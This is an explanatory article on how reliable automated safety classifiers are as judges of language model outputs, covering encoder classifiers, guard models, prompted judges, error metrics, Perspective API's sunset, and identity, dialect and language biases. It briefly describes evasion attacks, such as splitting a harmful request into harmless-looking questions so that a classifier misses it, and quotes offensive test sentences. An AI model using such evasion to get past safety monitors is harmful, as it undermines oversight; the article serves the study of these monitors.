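# How reliable are automated safety classifiers as judges of language model outputs?

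## How a safety classifier labels a model's output

A safety classifier is a trained model that takes a text, or a user's request together with a language model's reply, and returns a score or a label for harm. Chatbots produce far more text than people can check, so developers and researchers leave most of the checking to such classifiers. They use the results to compute benchmark scores, block replies, and set the rewards for training new models, so a classifier's mistakes can affect all three.

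Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help you poison your neighbour's dog." A person would call that reply safe.

### From text to label

Many of the smaller classifiers start from RoBERTa, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, made it by training BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, for longer and on about ten times as much English text. This first stage, called pretraining, picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), blanks out most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well. It doesn't use any labels for harmful text. RoBERTa usually comes in two sizes, base (12 layers and roughly 125 million parameters) and large (24 layers and 355 million). Chat models often have hundreds of times as many parameters.

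The classifier first splits the reply into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The vocabulary is built from bytes, so it can encode any string, including misspellings and emoji. A space counts as part of the word that follows it, so the same word can have two token numbers. In Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation, "Hello" is token 31414 at the start of a text and 20920 after a space. The software also adds a marker at each end of the text. The dog reply comes to a dozen or so tokens. The limit is 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, and the usual practice is to cut off the rest. The classifier therefore can't detect harmful content that appears only after the cut.

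Each token then becomes a list of numbers, 768 in the base model and 1,024 in the large one. Each encoder layer updates every list using the tokens on both sides, so the numbers for "poison" also come to depend on "can't help". After the last layer, the list for the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole text.

A small classification layer turns that summary into one raw score per label, called a logit. With two labels, the probability of "unsafe" is e^u / (e^s + e^u), where u and s are the logits for unsafe and safe. If the layer returns 1.9 for unsafe and 0.4 for safe (invented numbers), the probability is 0.82. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels a plain refusal "unsafe". Classifiers with several harm categories often compute a separate probability for each and flag the output if any of them crosses the threshold.

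There is no mathematical reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data and kept the best. *BEAVER* (2025), which computes guarantees about model behaviour, uses 0.5 with Detoxify, a small open toxicity classifier, but applies it after every generated token, so a reply counts as a violation if its score crosses the threshold at any point. A score of 0.82 means that 82% of such replies are harmful only if someone has calibrated the classifier against real data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticises Google's long-dominant toxicity scorer on this point, and its users mostly picked thresholds study by study.

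The classification layer starts with random weights and becomes useful through fine-tuning. The training program takes a labelled example, computes the probability, and measures the error with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For the dog reply, a score of 0.82 for unsafe gives a loss of 1.70 if the label is "safe" and 0.20 if it is "unsafe". The program then adjusts all the weights slightly, usually including the encoder's, to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. For general language tasks, Liu and colleagues used batches of 16 or 32 examples and ten passes over the data.

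The amount of labelled data varies widely. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, mention a RoBERTa-based classifier whose makers had people label 6,160 replies. Jeon and colleagues had 563,216 request-reply pairs, labelled by a majority vote of seven other automatic judges. They put all the replies to a given question in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a classifier could score well by memorising which questions tend to draw harmful answers.

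### Four kinds of judge

Encoder classifiers like this one compete with three other kinds of automatic judge.

| Judge | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | The reply | Refusal phrase present or absent |
| Encoder classifier | The reply, or request and reply, up to a length limit | A score for each label |
| Guard model | Harm categories or a policy, plus the request, the reply or a conversation | "Safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category or probability |
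| Prompted judge | Written criteria, usually with request and reply | A label or grade, often with reasons |

The crudest method is a keyword rule, which searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and treats any reply without one as compliance. Ran and colleagues reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safety training) from May 2023 to April 2024, and found this method in 23.1% of cases, making it the second most common. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses such a rule, counting a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, among them "i'm sorry", "i can't" and "advise against". Such phrases are only loosely connected to harm. The rule labels the dog reply correctly, but it would count "I won't help you with that" as compliance, because it contains none of the ten strings, and "I'm sorry to hear about the barking,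 here is what to do" as a refusal.

Guard models are generative language models that developers have fine-tuned to label requests or replies. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes three recent ones, which were built in quite different ways. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard by using reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to label content against a policy. NVIDIA adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a partly synthetic, multilingual set of safe and unsafe examples. Meta pruned a larger model to make the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and trained it on data from the earlier Llama Guards plus images and more languages. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

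A prompted judge is a general chat model given labeling instructions, with no special training. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in English and Somali, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort replies into refused, complied and unclear. The criteria specify how to label some ambiguous replies, such as counting a safety disclaimer followed by real instructions as complied. A prompted judge can also refuse to grade, as Claude did for 34 of the 800 pairs, 22 of them in Somali. Native speakers labeled those by hand, since leaving them out would have removed more Somali verdicts than English ones.

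### The reply alone, or the request too

The classifier's mistake on the dog reply is easy to explain if it received only the reply. A model trained mainly to spot hostile or dangerous language may give "poison" and "dog" more weight than the two words that turn the sentence into a refusal. The request makes it clear that the reply is repeating the user's words. The opposite mistake also happens, because a reply such as "Yes, but wait until they've gone to bed" looks innocent on its own but could be harmful, depending on the question.

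Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, argued for labelling question and answer as one unit. Their annotators called a pair safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 harm categories, so a harmful question with a good answer could be labelled safe. A RoBERTa classifier can also take the request and reply as one input, with a separator token between them. The two then share the 512-token limit, so a long jailbreak prompt may leave little room for the reply it produced. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT accept longer inputs.

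Filters have also begun to judge outputs in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, replaces a separate check on inputs with a classifier that evaluates the output together with its input, because coded or substituted words can look harmless in the output alone.

Even when a classifier sees the request, it can be unclear how to label a reply that repeats it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes a model that repeated a prompt about testing armour-piercing ammunition almost word for word, adding only a comma, and counts this as a failure. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), WildGuard's "harmful" label also covers replies that merely repeat the request or only begin to comply. Whether repetition counts as harmful or just useless depends on what the tester wants to know.

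A classifier may also not see the earlier turns of a conversation. Jeon and colleagues tested an attack they call decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into four harmless-looking questions and then asks the model to combine the answers. Their encoders received only the final question and reply. The smaller one, with 150 million parameters, missed 50.6% of harmful cases under this attack, compared with 42.2% overall. They attribute this to the missing turns, but the 400-million-parameter version received the same input and missed only 11.6%. The combined answer also contains the harmful material in one place, so missing context seems to be only part of the problem. These rates are rough because the paper describes its reference labels as belonging to the prompts, not to the individual replies.

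### Three jobs

To score a safety benchmark, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge labels each reply. Jailbreak tests usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a reply the judge labels harmful. Most judges are now language models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) calls them the de facto standard, and *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) names prompted judges and guard models as the typical choices. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) scores ten safety benchmarks with a single prompted judge, GPT-4.1 mini, so any systematic error in that model's labels can affect all ten results. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three guard models and labels a reply unsafe when two of them agree that it is. Small classifiers are still used mainly in tests of toxic language, as in *BEAVER*.

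Judges built for the same task may measure different things. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that each has its own definition of a successful jailbreak. Some check whether the model complied, while others check whether the text falls into a listed category of harm. A vague, useless answer to a dangerous question can therefore count as a success under one definition and a failure under another.

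The second job is filtering: a classifier checks traffic while people are using the model, and blocks or reroutes what it flags. Speed matters more here than in a benchmark. On the same eight-GPU machine, with eight texts at a time, Jeon and colleagues got 245 verdicts a second from their smaller encoder and 1.3 from Llama Guard 4. The median wait was 3.6 milliseconds for the encoder and 718 for the guard model. One answer is to use both kinds in sequence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content related to topics such as biology or self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. OpenAI's technical report *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy, which is another reason to keep the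 small ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a new set of classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding.

The third use is supplying a training reward. The model writes replies, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ji and colleagues trained two scorers from people's rankings, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and used both to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. A prompted judge can also supply the reward, as OpenAI's rule-based reward models did for GPT-4. One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested in 2026 instead uses a judge's verdict as a reward to search for prompts whose replies the judge will label harmful. Classifiers are also used earlier, to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues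 found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective scores to remove toxic text from that data.

### Counting the errors

With "positive" meaning "labelled unsafe", a verdict can turn out in four ways.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | True positive | False negative |
| Truly safe | False positive | True negative |

The false negative rate is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge labels safe. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe outputs, such as the dog reply, that it labels unsafe. Recall is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge flags, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe.

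Precision depends heavily on how common harm is, which the two error rates do not capture. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half unsafe. But harm is rare in ordinary use. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives a rate of 0.88% for harassment in one stream of production traffic. Among 100,000 such conversations, the same classifier would catch 792 of the 880 that contain harassment but also flag 4,956 that don't, which lowers its precision to 14%.

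These measures all depend on a fixed threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If three unsafe replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the unsafe reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) note in *Whispering Experts* that random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of safe and unsafe outputs. A high AUROC does not show that the threshold is well chosen. The smaller encoder in Jeon and colleagues' study reached 0.939 but still missed 42.2% of harmful cases at its chosen threshold.

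Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two judges each flag 10% of replies and agree on 90% of them. Judges flagging at random at those rates would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.44. In Jeon and colleagues' panel, the prompted judges from SorryBench and AILuminate, two safety benchmarks, had a kappa of 0.668. StrongReject, which grades how fully a reply complies, had a kappa of 0.033 with a judge that prompted Claude for a safety verdict, although both ran on the same underlying model.

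## What the training labels teach, and whose language is misjudged

A safety classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' decisions. Their labels reflect the definition of harm they used, how a research team collected the texts, and their own sense of what is rude or threatening. Training can't separate what the labels were meant to capture from the rest. A low score means only that a reply doesn't resemble the texts those annotators marked as harmful.

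### Toxicity, hate speech and harmful compliance

Toxicity mostly means rudeness. Perspective API, the toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, is designed to detect a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one, so "I hate immigrants" qualifies and "You make me sick" usually doesn't. Harmful compliance, which jailbreak tests try to measure, means that a chatbot helped with a harmful request, whatever its tone.

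Suppose the user who wanted to poison a neighbour's dog gets this reply: "Of course! Mix it into some minced beef and put the bowl out after dark. Good luck!" A toxicity classifier is unlikely to score the reply highly, because it contains no insults, swearing or mention of any group. A refusal worded "No, you sick bastard" would probably score near the top.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, collected cases like this for Perspective. They wrote 250 sentences in ten categories, including blackmail, sexual harassment and stereotyping, and rated for themselves how likely each one was to drive a reader away. Perspective gave a score of 11.6% to a blackmailer's offer to keep a secret in return for obedience. It gave 35.8% to "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" and 67.2% to "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave". With a cutoff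 of 50%, it caught 5% of the sentences they considered toxic. Its everyday miss rate is surely lower, because they wrote most of the sentences to defeat it and kept 15 of the 25 in each category only after checking its score. Perspective also flagged all 18 of the harmless sentences that contained a swear word, which is harder to dismiss.

Benchmarks differ just as much in what they call unsafe. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven of them into one test in which a model either flags an item or doesn't. BeaverTails contains requests with replies, while WildGuard's items are prompts alone. ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, which people rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, and Ethics contains descriptions of people's actions, which count as unsafe if they are immoral. Hu kept these definitions separate instead of applying one policy to all the items. On the same items, four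 guard models raised fewer false alarms than six general chat models, but several of the guard models missed more harm of kinds that their documentation doesn't cover. One would expect this of models that learned a particular list of harms.

### Perspective API and the labels behind it

Perspective is the best-documented case of a classifier whose definition, labels and uses stopped matching one another. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, building on a collaboration with Wikimedia. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the *New York Times* comment sections.

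Researchers also came to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of which are critiques. Of the other 223 papers, 83 tested it as a baseline against other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and the rest filtered training data with it.

Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation rules joined these two conditions with "or". An annotator could call the comment "Damn, I'm an idiot, you were right all along" rude, but hardly anyone would leave a discussion over it, so it can get a toxic label without meeting the public definition. The labels therefore cover more than users of the score would expect, and the extra material is mostly text in which coarse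 words do no harm.

The second half of the definition, "likely to make people leave", is also doubtful as a claim about people. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. Toxic posts evidently repel some readers and hold the attention of others, so whether a text is likely to make people leave depends on the audience.

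Besides toxicity, Perspective scores attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw defines each in one sentence and doesn't explain how they relate to each other. Some researchers picked the attribute closest to their question, but others used the general toxicity score for hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference. When the toxicity score was used to detect incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) against human labels was only 0.33, even at the best threshold. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, though a typical chatbot reply is several times longer, and its published documentation doesn't mention this limit.

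Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's annotators were, and it retrained the model without announcing each update. Outsiders can therefore measure the model's biases but can't trace them to the annotators, the instructions or the choice of texts.

Jigsaw's Perspective service will stop on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it won't help users migrate directly. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later researchers can still compare other classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but they won't be able to use it to score a new model's replies.

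Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, also reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. They warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Guard models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy in the prompt, so people can read the definition, but whoever writes the prompt chooses it.

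### How an identity word becomes a false signal

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to how often certain words appeared in the training data, which was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

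In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), compared with 6% of those containing "heterosexual".

Training rewards a classifier for matching those proportions. If the word "gay" were the only clue, the classifier would minimize its average cross-entropy loss by giving every comment that contains it a score of 0.58, which is over the usual threshold. In a long comment about a film or a court case, the other words can lower the score. "I am a gay man" contains almost no other clues, and toxic comments in this dataset also tended to be short. This could happen even if no annotator were prejudiced and every label were correct, because the problem lies in which comments people had written and the team had collected.

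Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by inserting identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". They could then compare error rates between terms across the resulting 77,000 examples, half of which were toxic.

AUROC (the chance that a random unsafe text outscores a random safe one) can miss this kind of bias entirely if researchers compute it separately for each group. In a made-up example from the same paper, a model gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Its AUROC is 0.93 within each of the three groups but drops to 0.79 when they are pooled, because harmless comments containing "short" outscore toxic comments containing "tall". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019)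 later proposed a set of threshold-free measures for such shifts, since the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a model appears.

### How a dialect becomes a false signal

Training labels are part of the reason classifiers misjudge dialect. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two sentences with the same meaning that Perspective scored very differently: "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%.

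Sap and colleagues examined this bias in two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Davidson and colleagues built the first, of about 25,000 tweets, by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech. Founta and colleagues gathered the second, of about 100,000. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model of word use. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

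Next they trained a classifier on each collection. Of the tweets that annotators had *not* marked offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. So the classifiers flagged AAE more readily than their annotators had. Overall accuracy hid this. On the first collection it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), because annotators had marked nearly all the AAE tweets there as offensive, and a classifier that labels almost all AAE offensive will usually match them.

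The same pattern appeared in new tweets. In a separate collection of 56 million, the first classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their own race, it was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally offensive in both groups. Sap and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it.

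An experiment on annotators gives the best evidence that some of the labels were at fault. Sap and colleagues collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets, five per tweet in each condition. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), the average answer to whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 with the text alone to 0.44 in each of the other two conditions. The average answer to whether the tweet offended the worker personally changed significantly only with the race instructions, from 0.33 to 0.25. Part of the drop may come from workers not wanting to look prejudiced, and 75% of them were white. Still, the tweets were the same in every condition, so the original labels depended on what annotators assumed about the speaker.

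Later classifiers have the same weakness. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that toxic-bert, from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, penalises African American English (AAE) at every threshold, so a moderator can't remove the gap by changing the threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score replies during chatbot training. The models agreed with people's preferences about 4% less often on African American language than on mainstream white English, and often scored the mainstream version higher.

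*Not Safe for All* (2026) compared the effects of dialect and random typos on the text filters that guard image generators. Several dialects changed the filters' error rates substantially, while a matching amount of typos barely changed them, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the effect of those dialects. Indian English was an exception, with almost no gap between its effect and that of typos, so a departure from standard grammar isn't enough by itself to cause such a gap.

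### Slurs, negation and quotation

Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck to test which distinctions a classifier can make, whereas an ordinary test set gives only an average. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and settled on 29 functional tests, each for one kind of expression. Eighteen cover hateful text, and the other 11 cover harmless text that looks similar, such as a reclaimed slur (a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves) or a reply that quotes hate in order to condemn it. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

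They ran four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT fine-tuned on the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had examined. The others were Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
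| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja did well on negation only because it let nearly everything through. The other three could tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so they had learned more than a list of bad words, but they failed on sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", where one word reverses the meaning. The chatbot's refusal to help poison the dog has the same form. HateCheck contains no chatbot replies, so its rates don't transfer directly to them, but a classifier that fails these tests is a poor choice for scoring refusals.

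The two BERT models had the same design but different training data, so the data probably explains why their errors differed. On sentences that differed only in the group they targeted, the model trained on the Davidson tweets got 34.9% right when the target was women and about 70% right for every other group. The model trained on the Founta tweets did worst when the target was disabled people, getting 37.1% right. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks the weakness that test checks for.

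### Other languages and newer guard models

A classifier can misjudge a language both by flagging harmless words and by missing local insults. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found both errors in Perspective. It gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. An abusive Hindi word in a short sentence, written in the Latin script that Indian social media users often use, scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

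They selected words systematically, taking tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines and finding the words that were unusually common, in each country, among the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences and recorded how the score changed. Words such as "Muslim" and "feminist" raised the score most in moderately toxic sentences, while some local slurs hardly changed it. Twenty-five raters from each country mostly agreed that the slurs were offensive and the identity words weren't. Perspective changed after 2021, so the exact scores are out of date. *Toxic Bias* (2023) later found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic.

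Guard models start from much larger multilingual language models, so they might do better. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three of them in eleven languages, along with a word list and a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. They used HateCheck and its successor *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts the tests to ten more languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. One set of cases was harmless text that resembles hate, and the other was implicit hate, with no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows the percentage of harmless cases flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed.

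| Language | XLM-RoBERTa classifier | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8 / 42.1 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Spanish | 55.7 / 29.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Arabic | 43.9 / 51.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7 / 18.6 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The XLM-RoBERTa classifier did little better than chance at ranking implicit hate above the harmless look-alikes, with an AUROC ranging from 0.52 in English to 0.64 in Hindi. The guard models were much better in English and eight other languages. Across those nine languages, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Qwen3Guard produces the fewest false positives in Hindi, but that measure alone is misleading because the model also misses most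 of the hate in Hindi.

Native-speaking annotators did reliably better than the systems in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The size of the failure is less certain than that count suggests. All three authors work for or advise a company that sells systems of the kind they recommend. They gave the guard models each sentence as if it were a user's request to a chatbot. These models are meant to apply a broad safety policy to requests and replies, so some of PolyGuard's false alarms may reflect a stricter policy than HateCheck's. The sentences also come from templates, only about 20 of which express implicit hate in each language.

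Rankings of languages by error rate are unreliable when the test uses few templates. Sabadin and colleagues show by simulation that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of about 9 points between the best and the worst. For the larger Qwen3Guard, chance would produce a gap of 23.5 points in the rate of missed hate, but the actual gap between English and Hindi was 68.6 points. Its differences in false positives between languages were no larger than chance would produce.

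### Attempts at repair

The simplest way to correct for a misleading word is to add harmless examples of it to the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic, chosen so that comments with each identity term became toxic about as often as comments in general. By the figures above, balancing "gay" alone would take about 3,200 of these passages. They also matched the additions by length. The AUROC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, compared with 0.946 for a control with the same number of random passages. On ordinary comments it stayed about the same (0.960 before, 0.959 after). The method gives a small gain and requires a list of words to balance. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gets comparable results without new data by weighting existing examples differently in training, but it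 also requires the word list.

Nobody can write such a list for a dialect, which shows up in grammar, spelling and thousands of ordinary words. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) therefore tried automatic methods on RoBERTa-large, using 86,000 of the Founta tweets, in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. One method trains RoBERTa alongside a small helper model that receives only the tweet's estimated dialect. RoBERTa gains little by learning what the helper already predicts, and the researchers discard the helper after training. Another method keeps only the third of the training data that RoBERTa found hardest, on the theory that a shortcut can solve the easy examples.

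They also tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The table gives the percentage of harmless AAE tweets flagged as toxic, and the percentage of all tweets flagged in a separate collection from users who reported their race.

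| Training | Harmless AAE tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| With helper model | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 |

Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced flagging of tweets from both groups of authors, but the ratio between the two groups' flagging rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling lowered the ratio to 1.53. The best of the methods aimed at swear words cut false positives on harmless tweets with swearing from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

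That accuracy figure is suspect because the test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels, so a less biased classifier will be marked wrong wherever the test labels are biased. Relabelling addresses the cause more directly, and it did best here even with a crude translator. Three of the paper's authors checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. They warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since it had probably learned little AAE and can add toxic language. They recommend human translations, and annotators who speak the dialect.

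Sabadin and colleagues raise a further problem with any fix that only makes a classifier less sensitive. Speakers of a dialect are also targets of abuse, sometimes in that dialect. Raising the threshold silences fewer of these speakers but also leaves more of them unprotected, so a team that reports a drop in false positives should also report false negatives for the same community.

### Errors and differences in values

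Annotators often disagree about harm. In the dialect experiment, the workers' agreement, measured by kappa across all three conditions combined, was 0.48 on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 0.30 on whether it offended them personally. Better annotators would remove only some of that disagreement.

A disagreement is an error when a fact about the text, or the wording of the agreed definition, would settle it. One tweet in the Founta collection is labelled toxic although its author is only complaining about being annoying, in words that include "piss". An annotator who mistakes a friendly AAE greeting for an insult, or who doesn't recognise a Hindi swear word, has misunderstood the text. A classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" makes the same kind of error. For 99.4% of the original HateCheck sentences, at least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label, so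 a classifier that disagrees with those labels can't be defended as reflecting a reasonable minority view.

Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because the people they interviewed disagreed about when it is hateful, and one called it "a value judgment thing". French speakers were divided over much plainer material. In the data that Sabadin and colleagues used, French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. Three of the four cases in which a guard model did as well as people were in French, probably because the people disagreed with the answer key. Two annotators may understand a hateful sentence equally well but disagree about whether it is acceptable to repeat it in order to condemn it, so the organisation that runs the classifier has to choose a rule.

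Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. These ratings reflect the annotators' values, but they can also be errors, because most written policies already specify which values apply. If a policy prohibits abuse of protected groups, an annotator who labels anti-Black abuse as acceptable has mislabelled it, even if the label is sincere.

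Raters in Nigeria found the group of words that Ghosh and colleagues expected to be harmless slightly more offensive than the group expected to contain local slurs. The supposedly harmless group included "feminist" and "Africans", but also "maggot". Developers of a classifier for Nigerian users would have to decide whether to follow those ratings or deliberately overrule them for a word like "feminist", because measuring agreement with the raters can't settle whether their ratings should be followed.

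Labels are usually combined by majority vote, which hides these cases. If two of five annotators call a comment toxic, it is recorded as safe, just like a comment nobody objected to. Piedras and colleagues object that this treats the majority's view as a fact about the text, and that people in a minority may be the ones the comment hurts. Training on the share of annotators who object keeps more information, but applying a cutoff of 0.5 to the resulting score discards it. Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective to report how much people agree and to document how answers differ between groups of annotators. A score of 0.4 would then mean that about four people in ten object, and a moderator could have a person review such a comment instead of approving it automatically.

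## Agreement with human judges, and what errors do to a reported rate

Studies that test judges usually set such disagreements aside by treating the majority's label, or the middle rating, as the truth. They then run the judge on the same replies and report how often it matches, which they call accuracy or agreement. This figure depends on the mix of replies in the test set as well as on the judge.

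### How one classifier scored on four test sets

HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has its own judge, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4. According to *HarmBench* (2024), this classifier performs about as well as GPT-4. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reran the classifier on the validation set of 596 replies, each labeled by three annotators. It matched the majority label on 90.1% of the replies.

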